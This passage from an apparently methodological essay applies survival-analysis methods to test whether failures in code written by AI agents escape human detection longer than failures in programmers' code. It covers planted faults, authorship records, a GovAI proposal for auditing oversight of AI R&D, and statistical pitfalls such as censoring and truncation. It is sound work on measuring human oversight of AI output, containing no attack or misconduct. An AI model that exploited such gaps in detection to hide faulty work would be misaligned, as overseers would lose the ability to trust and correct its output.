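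Vandehei and colleagues found that this method identified affected versions more accurately than three SZZ implementations. But it is unsuitable for testing whether automation slows detection, because it calculates latency from repair time. If agents' failures stayed hidden twice as long as people's but took the same time to repair, the method would give both the same latency. Using a separate multiple for each group would avoid this, but estimating the multiples requires enough failures in each group whose dates are already known.

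### Recording who or what wrote the code

Programmers often use AI without saying so, which makes human and AI work harder to compare. Suppose the true mean latency is 4 weeks for human failures and 8 for AI failures, but 40 percent of the failures in the "human" group come from unlabelled AI work. The mean for that group is then 5.6 weeks, and AI failures appear to take 1.4 times as long to detect instead of twice as long. The mean for the "human" group could also be too low, if programmers use unlabelled AI mainly for simple code whose failures are obvious.

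The record should include the tool and its version, what the person wrote or edited, and who decided to ship the result. A yes-or-no label would not solve the problem, because accepting a suggested line is very different from approving a feature that an agent wrote alone. Bainbridge's argument applies mainly to the second case, in which the person may never have learned how the code works. It is much easier to collect these details while people are working than to infer them from the code later.

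### A proposal for AI companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies using AI to develop AI keep a similar record for random samples of AI-generated work. Alan Chan and colleagues at GovAI, a research group on AI governance, published the proposal in March 2026. The samples could include code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring a training run. For each item, the company would record what kind of human review it received, how much AI helped with the review, what defects it had, how severe they were and when people discovered them. The company would then report the share of defective items and the time until discovery for each level of severity.

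Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this as "low to moderate" and say it would take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight. Defining a defect is fairly straightforward for code, but reasonable people may disagree about what counts as one in a scientific paper, and a paper's defects may be found only long after publication. Much work is part human and part AI, so companies may need systems to track who or what produced each part. Chan and colleagues mention a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Companies would also be hard to compare if they defined defects and reviews differently, and they may be reluctant to share figures that reveal poor oversight.

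The proposal would need two additions to test the latency hypothesis. It covers only AI-generated work, so companies would have to keep the same record for human work. They would also need to store actual dates, because the proposal's examples of when people might discover a defect are stages such as "after production", which could mean one day after release or two years after.

### Errors fixed before anyone commits the code

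Even a complete record of shipped changes omits errors that the author corrected before shipping. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) recovered some of them from the development of a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude. The session transcripts included every test run, so he could look for a failed test followed by an edit and then a pass. Some of these sequences were deliberate, because Claude had broken working code to check that a test would fail. Leith also had Claude classify the sequences, and a person checked every one it classified as an error and corrected two mistakes.

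Claude generated code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them (14.3 percent) it fixed a real error before committing. Eight of these errors were in the tests, four (3.8 percent of occasions) were in the program itself, and three were tests that Claude had not updated after a correct change. The 14.3 percent figure therefore overstates how often the program was wrong. It also leaves out errors that Claude's own tests missed.

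None of the 15 was an escaped failure, so none has a detection latency. They help explain an escape rate, because the same 2 percent can come from careful writing or from careless writing with good tests. Leith had no human figure for comparison, because programmers' corrections usually disappear in the same way. A company that kept transcripts only for its agents would see many more errors from them than from its programmers, even if both made the same number.

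## Estimating detection time when some failures are still unfound

Some escaped failures have no detection date because nobody has found them yet. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive, and their methods also work for software failures. Planted failures are the simplest case because the company knows when each one shipped and which ones are still undetected.

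Suppose a company plants ten failures in changes written by programmers, and counts the weeks from the day each one ships. People detect five of them, at weeks 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. The company removes two others at weeks 3 and 5, on dates it set in advance, before anyone has detected them. The last three are still undetected at week 12, when follow-up ends.

The five detected failures took an average of 4.6 weeks to find, but that average leaves out the three slowest.

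### A survival curve from ten planted failures

Kaplan and Meier showed how to use all ten in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958). To be undetected after four weeks, a failure has to get through the first week undetected, then the second, and so on. The failures still under observation in each week give an estimate of the chance of getting through that week, and the product of these chances is the estimated survival function. Weeks without a detection contribute a factor of 1, so the formula needs only the detection times:

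Ŝ(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all detection times tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of failures detected at time tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still at risk just before it, meaning that nobody has yet detected or removed them.

| Week | At risk | What happens | Factor | Ŝ after this week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Detection | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | Detection | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 | Removal | – | 0.80 |
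| 4 | 7 | Detection | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 6 | Removal | – | 0.69 |
| 7 | 5 | Detection | 4/5 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 4 | Detection | 3/4 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 3 | Follow-up ends | – | 0.41 |

A removal reduces the number at risk but does not lower the curve. After the removal at week 3, the seven remaining failures also represent the removed one, so each counts for 0.80/7, or 11.4 percent, of the original group instead of 10 percent.

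The median latency is 9 weeks, because that is when the curve first drops to half or below. The data can't give an ordinary mean, since nobody knows how long the last three failures would have lasted. They do give a restricted mean, the average time a failure spends undetected within the first 12 weeks. It equals the area under the curve up to week 12:

(1 × 1) + (0.90 × 1) + (0.80 × 2) + (0.69 × 3) + (0.55 × 2) + (0.41 × 3) ≈ 7.9 weeks.

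Kaplan and Meier advise reporting the restricted mean together with the share that survives to the time limit. Here the restricted mean is 7.9 weeks, and 41 percent of failures are still undetected at week 12.

Simpler calculations give wrong estimates. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*, a history of the method, explains that survival looks too high if researchers assume that everyone who left a study early survived to its end. For the planted failures, this assumption would give 5/10, or 50 percent, still undetected at week 12. Leaving out the two removed failures would give 3/8, or 37.5 percent.

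The error can be much larger than this. In one of Kaplan and Meier's examples, a laboratory tests 100 items for two years and another 1,000 for one year. Of these, 835 fail, 15 survive two years, and 250 survive their one-year test. If the laboratory ignored those 250, it would put two-year survival at 15/850, or 1.8 percent, while the product method gives 12.7 percent.

Ten failures are too few for a precise estimate. The usual formula for the variance is

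Var(Ŝ) ≈ Ŝ² × sum of dᵢ / [nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)],

which gives a standard error of 0.18 at week 12. The share still undetected could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 76 percent. The flat stretch after week 9 doesn't mean that the last three failures were impossible to find, either. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1977), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, warn against reading anything into such stretches unless many cases remain under observation.

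### Why failures leave the record

The Kaplan-Meier curve assumes independent censoring, meaning that removed failures would have been found at the same rate as those left in place. This is reasonable if the company fixed the removal dates in advance. If the company instead removed a planted failure whenever customers started complaining about the feature, somebody was probably about to find it, and the curve would be too high. If the company removed failures from features that hardly anyone used, where they would have lasted longest, the curve would be too low.

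A company cannot tell from the detection and removal times alone whether the assumption holds. As Kaplan and Meier point out, a model in which detection and removal are unrelated can fit any such set of times, and so can many models in which they are related. The company therefore has to record why it removed each failure. If removals were more common in one component, it can estimate a separate curve for each component, since removal and detection may be unrelated within a single component.

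Sometimes no later adjustment will help. When patients may have left a trial because their treatment was failing or had cured them, Peto and colleagues' only advice is to prevent such losses in the first place.

A company can calculate how much the assumption could matter. If people would have detected the two removed failures on the day of their removal, 30 percent of failures would have remained undetected at week 12, and the restricted mean would be 6.7 weeks. If nobody would have detected them by week 12, the figures would be 50 percent and 8.3 weeks. These limits are fairly close, but they would be far apart if the company had removed half the failures.

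If a programmer deletes faulty code during ordinary work, the deletion is a competing event. The Kaplan-Meier curve then estimates how long failures would last if nobody ever deleted code, which may not be what the company wants to know.

### Comparing two groups with the log-rank test

Suppose the company also plants ten failures in changes written by agents. People detect three of them, at weeks 6, 8 and 11. The company removes one at week 10, and six are still undetected at week 12.

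The log-rank test calculates how the detections would be divided between the groups if the detection hazard were the same in both. At week 6, for example, 5 of the programmers' failures and 10 of the agents' are still at risk. If all 15 are equally likely to be the one found then, the chance that it is one of the agents' is 10/15, or 0.67. Adding up these chances over all the detections gives the expected number of detections among the agents' failures.

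| Week | Programmers' failures at risk | Agents' failures at risk | Detected in | Expected among agents' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Programmers' work | 0.50 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | Programmers' work | 0.53 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | Programmers' work | 0.59 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | Agents' work | 0.67 |
| 7 | 5 | 9 | Programmers' work | 0.64 |
| 8 | 4 | 9 | Agents' work | 0.69 |
| 9 | 4 | 8 | Programmers' work | 0.67 |
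| 11 | 3 | 7 | Agents' work | 0.70 |
| Total | | | 5 programmers', 3 agents' | 4.98 |

People detected 3 of the agents' failures, compared with 4.98 expected, and 5 of the programmers', compared with 3.02 expected. Peto and colleagues combine these differences in a single statistic, using O for the observed number and E for the expected number:

X² = sum of (O − E)²/E = 1.98²/4.98 + 1.98²/3.02 ≈ 2.1.

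If the hazards were equal, chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 15 percent of the time. The agents' failures seem to go undetected longer, but eight detections are too few to confirm this.

Peto and colleagues describe a real trial in which 102 leukaemia patients received either the drug busulphan or radiotherapy. In the busulphan group, 40 patients died, compared with 51.95 expected. In the radiotherapy group, 50 died, compared with 38.05 expected. X² was 6.50, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large only about 1 percent of the time. The ratio of the death rates was about 0.6, a smaller difference than the ratio of 0.36 for the planted failures, calculated the same way. The evidence was still stronger because it came from 90 deaths instead of eight detections.

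### The Cox model and the hazard ratio

The log-rank test shows whether two groups differ, but a company also wants to know by how much. In *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, Cox (1972) proposed a model for estimating the difference. For two groups, it is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βz),

where z is 0 for programmers' work and 1 for agents' work. The function h₀(t) is the detection hazard for programmers' failures, and it can rise or fall with time in any way. The hazard for agents' failures is always e^β times as high, so e^β is the hazard ratio.

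Cox's method estimates the ratio without estimating h₀. It uses only which failure people found each time, given those still at risk. At week 6, with 5 programmers' failures and 10 agents' failures at risk, the probability that the next one found is an agent's is

10r / (5 + 10r),

where r is the hazard ratio. This is 0.67 if r is 1 and 0.50 if r is 0.5. The programmers' hazard cancels out because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Multiplying the probabilities for all eight detections gives a likelihood, and the estimate is the value of r that makes it largest.

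For the planted failures, that value is 0.36, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.08 to 1.5, so the data are compatible with agents' failures being found much more slowly or somewhat faster.

Under this model, the two groups' survival curves satisfy S₁(t) = S₀(t)^r, where r is the hazard ratio. If r is 0.5 and 41 percent of programmers' failures are still undetected at week 12, then √0.41, or 64 percent, of agents' failures are too.

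The model can also include severity, component and other characteristics, each with its own coefficient. The hazard ratio for agents then compares failures that are alike in these respects. Cox allowed the characteristics to change over time, which is useful if, for example, a feature becomes more popular after it ships.

### When the hazard ratio changes with time

A single hazard ratio describes the difference well only if the ratio is the same at every delay, an assumption called proportional hazards. This assumption did not hold in Wickens and Kessel's steering experiment, where people who watched noticed failures more slowly at first but faster later than people who steered.

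The same could happen with software. Suppose people find failures in programmers' code at a rate of 0.30 a week for the first four weeks, while the programmers still remember the code, and 0.05 a week after that. Suppose also that an automatic tool searches agents' code continuously and finds failures at a constant rate of 0.15 a week. The hazard ratio for agents' code relative to programmers' code is 0.5 for the first four weeks and 3 afterwards. The survival curves cross at week 10, when 22 percent of the failures in each group are still undetected.

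With a year of follow-up, the early and late differences would almost exactly cancel out in the log-rank test, so it would probably not detect a difference. *Statistical methods to derive efficacy estimates of anti-malarials*, a review of malaria trial methods, also warns that the test can miss a difference when curves cross. A Cox model with a single hazard ratio would estimate it at close to 1, which describes neither the first month nor the rest of the year.

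Cox suggested checking for such changes by adding a term that multiplies group by time. The hazard ratio becomes e^(β₁ + β₂t), and a β₂ clearly different from zero is evidence that the ratio rises or falls over time. This check works best for gradual changes, so a company should also plot the two survival curves.

Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend comparing restricted means, because these do not depend on proportional hazards. The difference between two restricted means is the area between the survival curves. In the software example, it depends heavily on the time limit:

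| Time limit | Programmers' failures | Agents' failures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 4.3 weeks undetected | 5.6 weeks undetected |
| 52 weeks | 7.8 weeks undetected | 6.7 weeks undetected |

Both rows are correct. Agents' failures spend more time undetected in the first 12 weeks, but less over the whole year because fewer of them stay undetected for months. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* notes that this difference can change sign when curves cross.

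The company therefore must choose the time limit before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could pick the one that supports its preferred conclusion. Royston and Parmar acknowledge this temptation in medical trials. A company that expects most damage to occur soon after release might choose 12 weeks, while one that worries about security holes in old code would need at least a year.

When hazards are proportional, a test of restricted means needs slightly more patients than the log-rank test. Royston and Parmar calculated the number of patients needed for a cancer trial with one year of recruitment and seven of follow-up. With a constant hazard ratio, the test of restricted means needed 424 patients and the log-rank test 415. The difference was larger in a design for a kidney cancer trial with a constant ratio, where restricted means needed about 8 percent more patients. When the ratio in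 the first trial rose from 0.53 in the first year to 1 in the eighth, restricted means needed 324 patients and the log-rank test 412.

### Failures detected between two audits

Sometimes a company knows only that people detected a failure between two audits. Suppose it plants another ten failures, and engineers fix the ones they find without recording when. Auditors check at week 4 and again at week 8. Three failures are gone at week 4, two are present at week 4 but gone at week 8, and four are still there at week 8. The auditors forget to check the tenth failure at week 4 and find it gone at week 8, so engineers could have detected it in either period.

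Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, gives a procedure for estimating the survival function from such records:

1. Start with any guess about the share of failures in each period, such as one third detected in weeks 0–4, one third in weeks 4–8 and one third later.
2. Divide the uncertain failure between its possible periods in proportion to the guess. Here it counts as half a failure in each of the first two periods, so the shares become 35, 25 and 40 percent.
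3. Repeat with the new shares. The uncertain failure now counts as 35/60, or 0.58, in the first period and 0.42 in the second.
4. Stop when the shares hardly change. In this example they settle at 36, 24 and 40 percent.

The estimated survival function is therefore 0.64 at week 4 and 0.40 at week 8. Turnbull showed that the procedure leads to the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the observed data most probable. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation for survival data* (Belzile, 2026) demonstrates a free package for the statistical language R that can do the calculation.

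The audits don't show exactly when between audits people found each failure, so the restricted mean over eight weeks could be anywhere from 4.2 weeks, if people found every failure at the start of its period, to 6.6 weeks, if they found every one at the end. More frequent audits would narrow this range.

Companies may record the date of the audit as the detection date. *The Statistical Evaluation of Treatment and Outcomes*, a review of cancer trials, reports that when a tumour grows between two hospital visits, researchers commonly record the date of the second visit, which overestimates the time to progression and reduces statistical power. This practice can also bias the comparison between programmers and agents if auditors check one group's work more often. Suppose the true mean latency is 4 weeks for both groups' failures, with a constant hazard. If auditors check programmers' work every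 week and agents' work every four weeks, the recorded means will be 4.5 and 6.3 weeks, so agents' failures will appear to last 40 percent longer only because of the schedule.

*The frequency of assessment of progression in randomized oncology clinical trials* found no significant difference in hazard ratios between trials with frequent scans and trials with infrequent ones. This is weak evidence against the concern, because researchers had chosen the schedules to suit each disease and its treatment, and the paper draws no firm causal conclusion. The two arms of a randomised trial also normally share a schedule, so any delay affects both. A company should likewise audit both groups the same number of days after shipping.

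### Designing a fair comparison

A company that lets teams decide when to use agents will probably compare different kinds of work. To avoid this, it can randomly assign each task in its backlog to a programmer or an agent. Each task should stay in its assigned group for the analysis, even if a programmer later rewrites the agent's code. Otherwise, the tasks that were hardest for agents would move into the programmers' group.

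Random assignment makes the tasks comparable, but not the real failures that escape from them, because programmers and agents may make different mistakes and reviewers may catch different ones. The company can remove this difference by planting the same faults in both groups' work. The comparison then measures how well people notice a given fault in agents' work and programmers' work, which is what Bainbridge's argument is about. It can't show whether agents' own mistakes are harder to see, as Bowkis and colleagues suspect. For that, the company also has to follow real failures and establish that the escape rates are equal.

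Assigning individual tasks could also hide the effect of complacency. If reviewers become complacent after months of good work by agents, they may also pay less attention to programmers' changes. Detection would then slow in both groups, and the hazard ratio would stay close to 1. Assigning whole teams would avoid most of this problem, because some teams would work mainly with agents and others mainly without them.

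Few companies would keep half their teams from using agents for long. In a staggered design, all teams eventually adopt them, but in random order. With twelve teams, for example, three could start every eight weeks. For most of the rollout, some teams have switched and others have not, so the company can compare them under the same conditions.

These comparisons have to be between teams at the same date because detection tools change. Suppose a new scanner doubles the detection hazard for all code on June 1, the day every team switches to agents. If agents' work halves the hazard, the two effects cancel out and a before-and-after comparison shows no change. Kaplan and Meier give a similar medical example, in which a change in surgical technique affects only the most recent patients in a study. If teams adopt agents at different times, the company can include the calendar month in the Cox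 model as a characteristic that changes while a failure is live.

Adjusting for calendar month should not remove the effect of every change, though. If teams get a new scanner only when they adopt agents, the scanner's effect is part of automation's effect on detection. Adjusting for the scanner would show only whether detection would slow if the tools stayed the same. A company deciding whether to use agents will probably want the overall effect first, and then this narrower one to find out why.

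A team may also switch to agents while failures in its older, human-written code are still undetected. The company should therefore record whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty change separately from how the team was working in each later week. If detection also slows for the older code after the switch, the cause is more likely a general drop in checking or attention than something about the agents' code.

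Every failure should have the same length of follow-up. If follow-up lasts 12 weeks, the company has to stop planting failures at least 12 weeks before it closes its records. Peto and colleagues recommend setting a common stopping date for everyone in a trial and ignoring deaths just after it, because researchers who include deaths they happen to hear of will exaggerate the risk. They also found that people tend to remember events as more recent than they were. Engineers who try to recall in June when they first noticed a fault might say May when they noticed it in March, so the company should record detections as they happen.

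The company should also compare failures of similar severity in similar components. Suppose people detect each failure in payment code at a rate of 0.5 a week and each failure in an archive at 0.1 a week, whether a programmer or an agent wrote the code. If 70 percent of programmers' failures but only 30 percent of agents' are in payment code, and the rest are in the archive, then 30 percent of programmers' failures and 51 percent of agents' will be undetected after four weeks, only because the failures are in different components.

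Peto and colleagues deal with this by dividing cases into strata. For the planted failures, a company could calculate observed and expected detections separately for each stratum, such as severe payment failures or minor payment failures, and then add up the results. They advise against using more than three characteristics without thousands of cases, because the strata become too small. The characteristics must also come from records made at the start, so that a failure's duration cannot influence its severity rating.

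### How many detections are enough

The precision of the hazard ratio depends mainly on the number of detections, and adding failures that nobody finds hardly improves it. The *CBU statistics Wiki's* page *Survival analysis sample size calculations* gives a formula that Schoenfeld published in 1983:

D = (z₁ + z₂)² / [p(1 − p)(log HR)²].

D is the number of detections needed in both groups together, p is the share of failures in one group, and HR is the hazard ratio the company wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the true ratio is HR, z₂ is 0.84. With equal groups, p is one half and the formula becomes D = 4(z₁ + z₂)²/(log HR)², which Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives.

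The table also shows how many failures the company would have to plant if the hazard for programmers' failures is 0.25 a week and follow-up lasts 12 weeks.

| Reduction in the hazard | Hazard ratio | Detections needed | Planted failures per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5 | 66 | 39 |
| One third | 0.67 | 191 | 106 |
| 20 percent | 0.8 | 631 | 340 |
| 10 percent | 0.9 | 2,829 | 1,503 |

A company that plants 20 failures a week could plant enough within a month to detect a halved hazard. Detecting a 20 percent reduction would take 34 weeks of planting, during which the company's tools and staff might change a great deal. If automation instead doubled the hazard, so that failures were found faster, 66 detections would give the same chance of detecting the change as they do for a halved hazard, because the test is two-sided.

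The company would have to plant many more failures if they are hard to find. If programmers' failures take a year on average to detect instead of four weeks, and the hazard of detection is half as high for agents' failures, people will detect only about 16 percent of all planted failures within 12 weeks. The company would then have to plant about 210 in each group to get 66 detections in total. Longer follow-up would reduce that number but delay the answer.

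Several features of a real study raise the number of detections needed. If only 20 percent of the failures are in agents' work, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and the company needs 103 detections instead of 66. Failures in the same team also tend to have similar latencies because the same people look for them. When whole teams are assigned, the usual approximate correction is to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of failures per team and ρ is the correlation between their latencies. With ten failures per team and a correlation of 0.05, the requirement rises from 66 to 96.

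Adjusting for other characteristics can raise or lower the sample size needed. *Sample-size calculations for the Cox proportional hazards regression model with nonbinary covariates* (2000) gives a factor for increasing the sample size when the model includes additional characteristics. The increase is large if agents mostly work on certain components, because the effect of the agents is then hard to separate from that of the component. In a randomised study the two are nearly unrelated, and adjustment usually helps. *Estimation of combined treatment effects by restricted mean survival time*, a medical paper from 2026, says that adjustment generally increases power and reduces the number of patients needed.

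Schoenfeld's formula is an approximation. *Asymptotic validity of Schoenfeld's sample size formula* (2026) re-examines it because the classical derivation calculates the information from each detection as if the groups did not differ. For groups of equal size, that amount is 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25. If the hazard is half as high in agents' work, however, only a third of the early detections will be in agents' work, and each early detection will provide 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22. The figure of 66 is therefore slightly too low, and a company planning a study should check it by simulation.

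A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the hazards are equal. If a study with 66 detections estimated a hazard ratio of exactly 1, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.62 to 1.6. The company could rule out a halved hazard, but the detection hazard for agents' failures might still be 20 or 30 percent lower than for programmers' failures.

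## Failures missing from the data and failures never found

For real failures, unlike planted ones, a company usually has only a bug tracker to go by, and a failure enters the tracker when somebody reports it. An undetected failure therefore has no record there, not even one with a blank detection date.

The right method depends on which failures the data leave out. The Kaplan-Meier method gives wrong answers on a bug tracker because every failure in the tracker has a detection date. The calculation therefore has no censored cases, and the curve falls to zero at the longest latency on record, as if people had found every failure by then.

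| Data | What is unknown | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Planted failures | When people will detect the ones still live | Kaplan-Meier and Cox, with censoring |
| Found failures only, as in a bug tracker | How many others exist, and how long they last | Methods for right truncation |
| All shipped changes, followed over time | Which of the changes without a known failure are sound | Mixture cure models |

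### Why failures in new code look quickly found

Data are right-truncated when they include only cases in which the event happened before the data were collected. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of data on people who had died of COVID-19 by April 5, 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on March 31 is included only if they died within five days, while someone whose symptoms began on March 20 could have survived for up to 16 days. People who fell ill later therefore seem to have died faster, even if the disease took the same course in them as in those who fell ill earlier.

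Suppose programmers' failures and agents' failures both take 40 weeks on average to detect, with a constant hazard. The programmers' code all shipped 156 weeks ago and the agents' code 26 weeks ago. With a true mean of μ weeks and a follow-up of τ weeks, the mean latency among the failures people have found is

μ − τ / (e^(τ/μ) − 1).

Programmers' failures and agents' failures take equally long to find. Among the failures in the bug tracker, however, the detection time is 36.8 weeks for the programmers' and 11.6 weeks for the agents', so people appear to find the agents' failures three times as fast. This is because people have found 98 percent of the programmers' failures but only 48 percent of the agents', and the agents' failures that take longest to find are not yet in the tracker.

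If both groups had shipped code at a steady rate over their 156 and 26 weeks, the averages would be even lower, at 27.7 and 7.8 weeks, because most of the code would have had less than the full period for its failures to be found. Growth makes the bias worse. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* explains that truncation shortens observed delays most while an epidemic is growing, because many of the cases are recent. If a company's output grows by 2 percent a week for years, the failures in its tracker will have a mean latency of about 22 weeks when the true mean is 40.

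Giving both groups the same follow-up removes the false difference, but it also nearly removes a real one. For instance, if we count only failures that people found within 26 weeks of shipping, in code shipped at least 26 weeks ago, both averages are 11.6 weeks. But if agents' failures actually took 80 weeks to find on average, the mean among those found within 26 weeks would still be only 12.3 weeks. With 100 found failures in a group, chance alone typically moves the average by about as much as this difference.

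The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to a software package for right-truncated data, shows the same thing in a simulation. One group's hazard is more than seven times the other's, but after severe truncation the two groups' observed times look almost identical.

Slower detection would still reduce the number of failures found, since people would find 28 percent of the agents' failures within 26 weeks instead of 48 percent. But a company can't interpret the number found unless it knows how many escaped.

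### Counting backwards from detection

Researchers met this problem in the 1980s when they tried to measure how long AIDS takes to develop after infection. They knew when some patients had been infected because those patients had caught the virus from a blood transfusion. But nobody knew how many people transfusions had infected, and the records covered only those who had already developed AIDS. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988) explain this problem and address it by analysing the data in reverse time.

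The reverse-time hazard is the chance that detection took exactly j months, given that it took j months or less. A company can estimate this from found failures alone, provided it uses only code old enough for a delay of j months to have shown up. Seaman and colleagues give the formula

F̂(t) = product of (1 − Dⱼ/Mⱼ) over all delays j longer than t,

where Dⱼ is the number of failures found after exactly j months, and Mⱼ is the number found after j months or less in code that is at least j months old.

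Suppose a company's output doubles every month and it closes its records at the end of March.

| Shipped in | Found the same month | Found one month later | Found two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| February | 60 | 40 | – |
| March | 120 | – | – |

Of the 280 failures found, 210 turned up in the month they shipped, or 75 percent. To correct this figure, the company starts with the longest delay:

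1. For a delay of two months, only January's code is old enough. People found 10 of its 60 known failures after two months, so the factor is 1 − 10/60, or 0.83.
2. For a delay of one month, January's and February's code are both old enough. People found 150 of their failures within a month, 60 of them after exactly one month. The factor is 1 − 60/150, or 0.60.
3. The corrected share found in the same month is 0.83 × 0.60, or 50 percent.

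The 50 percent is a share of the failures found within two months, not of all failures. The company might have shipped 420 failures, all found within two months, or 700, of which 40 percent go undetected for longer. Both would produce the same table. In general, the method gives the distribution of delays only among failures found within the longest observable delay.

Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989), in *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment*, found the same limit in the transfusion data. The data were not enough to reliably estimate the total number of people infected, or percentiles such as the median incubation time. According to the *coxrt vignette*, the longest follow-up in the data it uses was 3.5 years, and AIDS can take longer than that to develop.

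The estimate can also be very imprecise, because only the oldest code contributes to the factor for the longest delay, and that factor affects every earlier point on the curve. Seaman and colleagues advise choosing a shorter maximum delay if few cases have been followed for long enough. In the example, this would mean dropping January's ten slowest failures and estimating the shares within one month.

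A company could get past the limit by assuming a shape for the whole curve, such as a constant hazard. Each found failure then contributes f(x)/F(t) to the likelihood, the probability of its latency x given that people found it within the t weeks available. Regulators hear only of the drug reactions that somebody reports, so *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* compares a corrected likelihood with a naive one that uses f(x) alone. But found failures cannot confirm the assumed shape beyond the longest observable delay. Seaman and colleagues warn that the curve might fit perfectly up to that point while some cases take far longer, as COVID-19 deaths might if ventilators kept some patients alive for a long time. A software fault that only a rare input triggers could also take far longer to find.

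Planting failures is a better way to fill the gap. If people find 60 percent of the planted failures within two months, and real failures are equally easy to find, then the 50 percent becomes 30 percent of all failures, and January's 60 known failures imply that 100 escaped.

In *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times*, Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991) compared groups by assuming that the reverse-time hazards are proportional. The share found by time t in one group is then a power of the share in the other, F₁(t) = F₀(t)^θ. An advantage is that θ stays the same whether F refers to all failures or only to those found within the follow-up. However, θ differs from the ordinary hazard ratio. In the example with true means of 40 and 80 weeks and 26 weeks of follow-up, the ordinary ratio is 0.5, but θ calculated halfway through the follow-up is only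 about 1.13, where 1 would mean no difference.

Estimating the ordinary hazard ratio requires a guess about how many cases last longer than the follow-up. In the *coxrt vignette*'s analysis of the transfusion data, patients aged 59 or under developed AIDS at 3.2 times the rate of older patients if none of the older patients took longer than the maximum follow-up to develop it. The ratio was 4.1 if 20 percent of the older patients took longer, and about 7.7 if 55 percent did. A company could report a similar range for agents' failures.

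### Dormant defects

*An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs* (Chen, Nagappan and colleagues, 2014) examined 20 open-source systems from the Apache Software Foundation. It counted a bug as dormant if it was introduced in one version but not reported until after the next version was out. In the median version, 33 percent of the bugs introduced were dormant. Of the bugs reported against the median version, 18.9 percent dated from an earlier one.

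The 33 percent figure is probably too low, since the study includes only bugs that people reported and fixed. The study also leaves out about a quarter of the fixed bugs because their reports did not name an affected version.

Dormant bugs took a median of 5 days to fix, compared with 8 for other bugs, even though their fixes were almost twice as large. More experienced developers usually fixed them, which may explain the speed. This is another reason not to estimate detection latency from repair time.

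Dormant bugs also distort data sets that label code as faulty or sound. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* labelled the classes (units of Java code) in the first eight releases of the Apache project BookKeeper twice, once with the information available at the time and once with the project's full history. The early labels marked 167 classes as faulty and the later ones marked 836, with classes counted separately in each release, so the early labels had missed 80 percent of the faulty classes. The share missed ranged from 2 to 82 percent across the 19 projects studied. The paper says that most projects lost more than half, but by its own counts only 8 did.

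The same researchers trained programs to predict which classes were faulty. With the early labels, the programs' median recall, the share of faulty classes they caught, was about 90 percent lower than with the later ones. A company could slow detection by using such a program to decide which changes need a closer look. Because reports of faults in new code are missing from the training data, the program would rate new code as safe, and reviewers would look elsewhere.

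Leaving out recent code reduces the problem, but a company may have to leave out a lot. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi, 2020) reports that, on average, the labels missed more than half unless more than the last 20 percent of releases were dropped. In one project, Storm, reducing the expected share missed to 1 percent required dropping 18 of the 36 releases. A company that adopted agents recently would have to leave out nearly all of its agent-written code.

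### Faulty code that disappears first

Competing events, such as deleting faulty code before anyone detects the failure, affect the comparison if agents rewrite code more often than people do.

The cumulative incidence function gives the probability that somebody has detected a failure by time t, allowing for the chance that the code disappears first:

I(t) = ∫ h(s) S(s) ds, from 0 to t,

where h(s) is the detection hazard and S(s) is the probability that the failure is still in the product at time s, neither detected nor deleted.

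In this example, people detect 20 percent of live failures each month in both groups, but 40 of the agents' failures disappear at the end of the first month.

| | Programmers' failures | Agents' failures |
|---|---|---|
| Live at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Detected in month 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Deleted at the end of month 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Live at the start of month 2 | 80 | 40 |
| Detected in month 2 | 16 | 8 |
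| Detected in total | 36 | 28 |

The cumulative incidence after two months is 36 percent for programmers' failures and 28 percent for agents'. If a company treated the deletions as censoring, the Kaplan-Meier method would give 36 percent for both, because it estimates what the incidence would have been without the deletions.

The cause-specific hazard counts only the failures still in the product as at risk. In the second month it is 8/40 for agents' failures and 16/80 for programmers', or 20 percent for both, so the hazard ratio is 1. The Fine-Gray model, which Jason Fine and Robert Gray published in 1999, also counts deleted failures as at risk, although nobody can detect them any more. The second month's figures are then 8/80 and 16/80, a ratio of 0.5.

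The latency hypothesis is about how readily people notice an existing failure, so the relevant measure is the cause-specific hazard. A Fine-Gray ratio below 1 could simply mean that agents delete more code. The Fine-Gray model is useful for predicting how many failures will ever be found.

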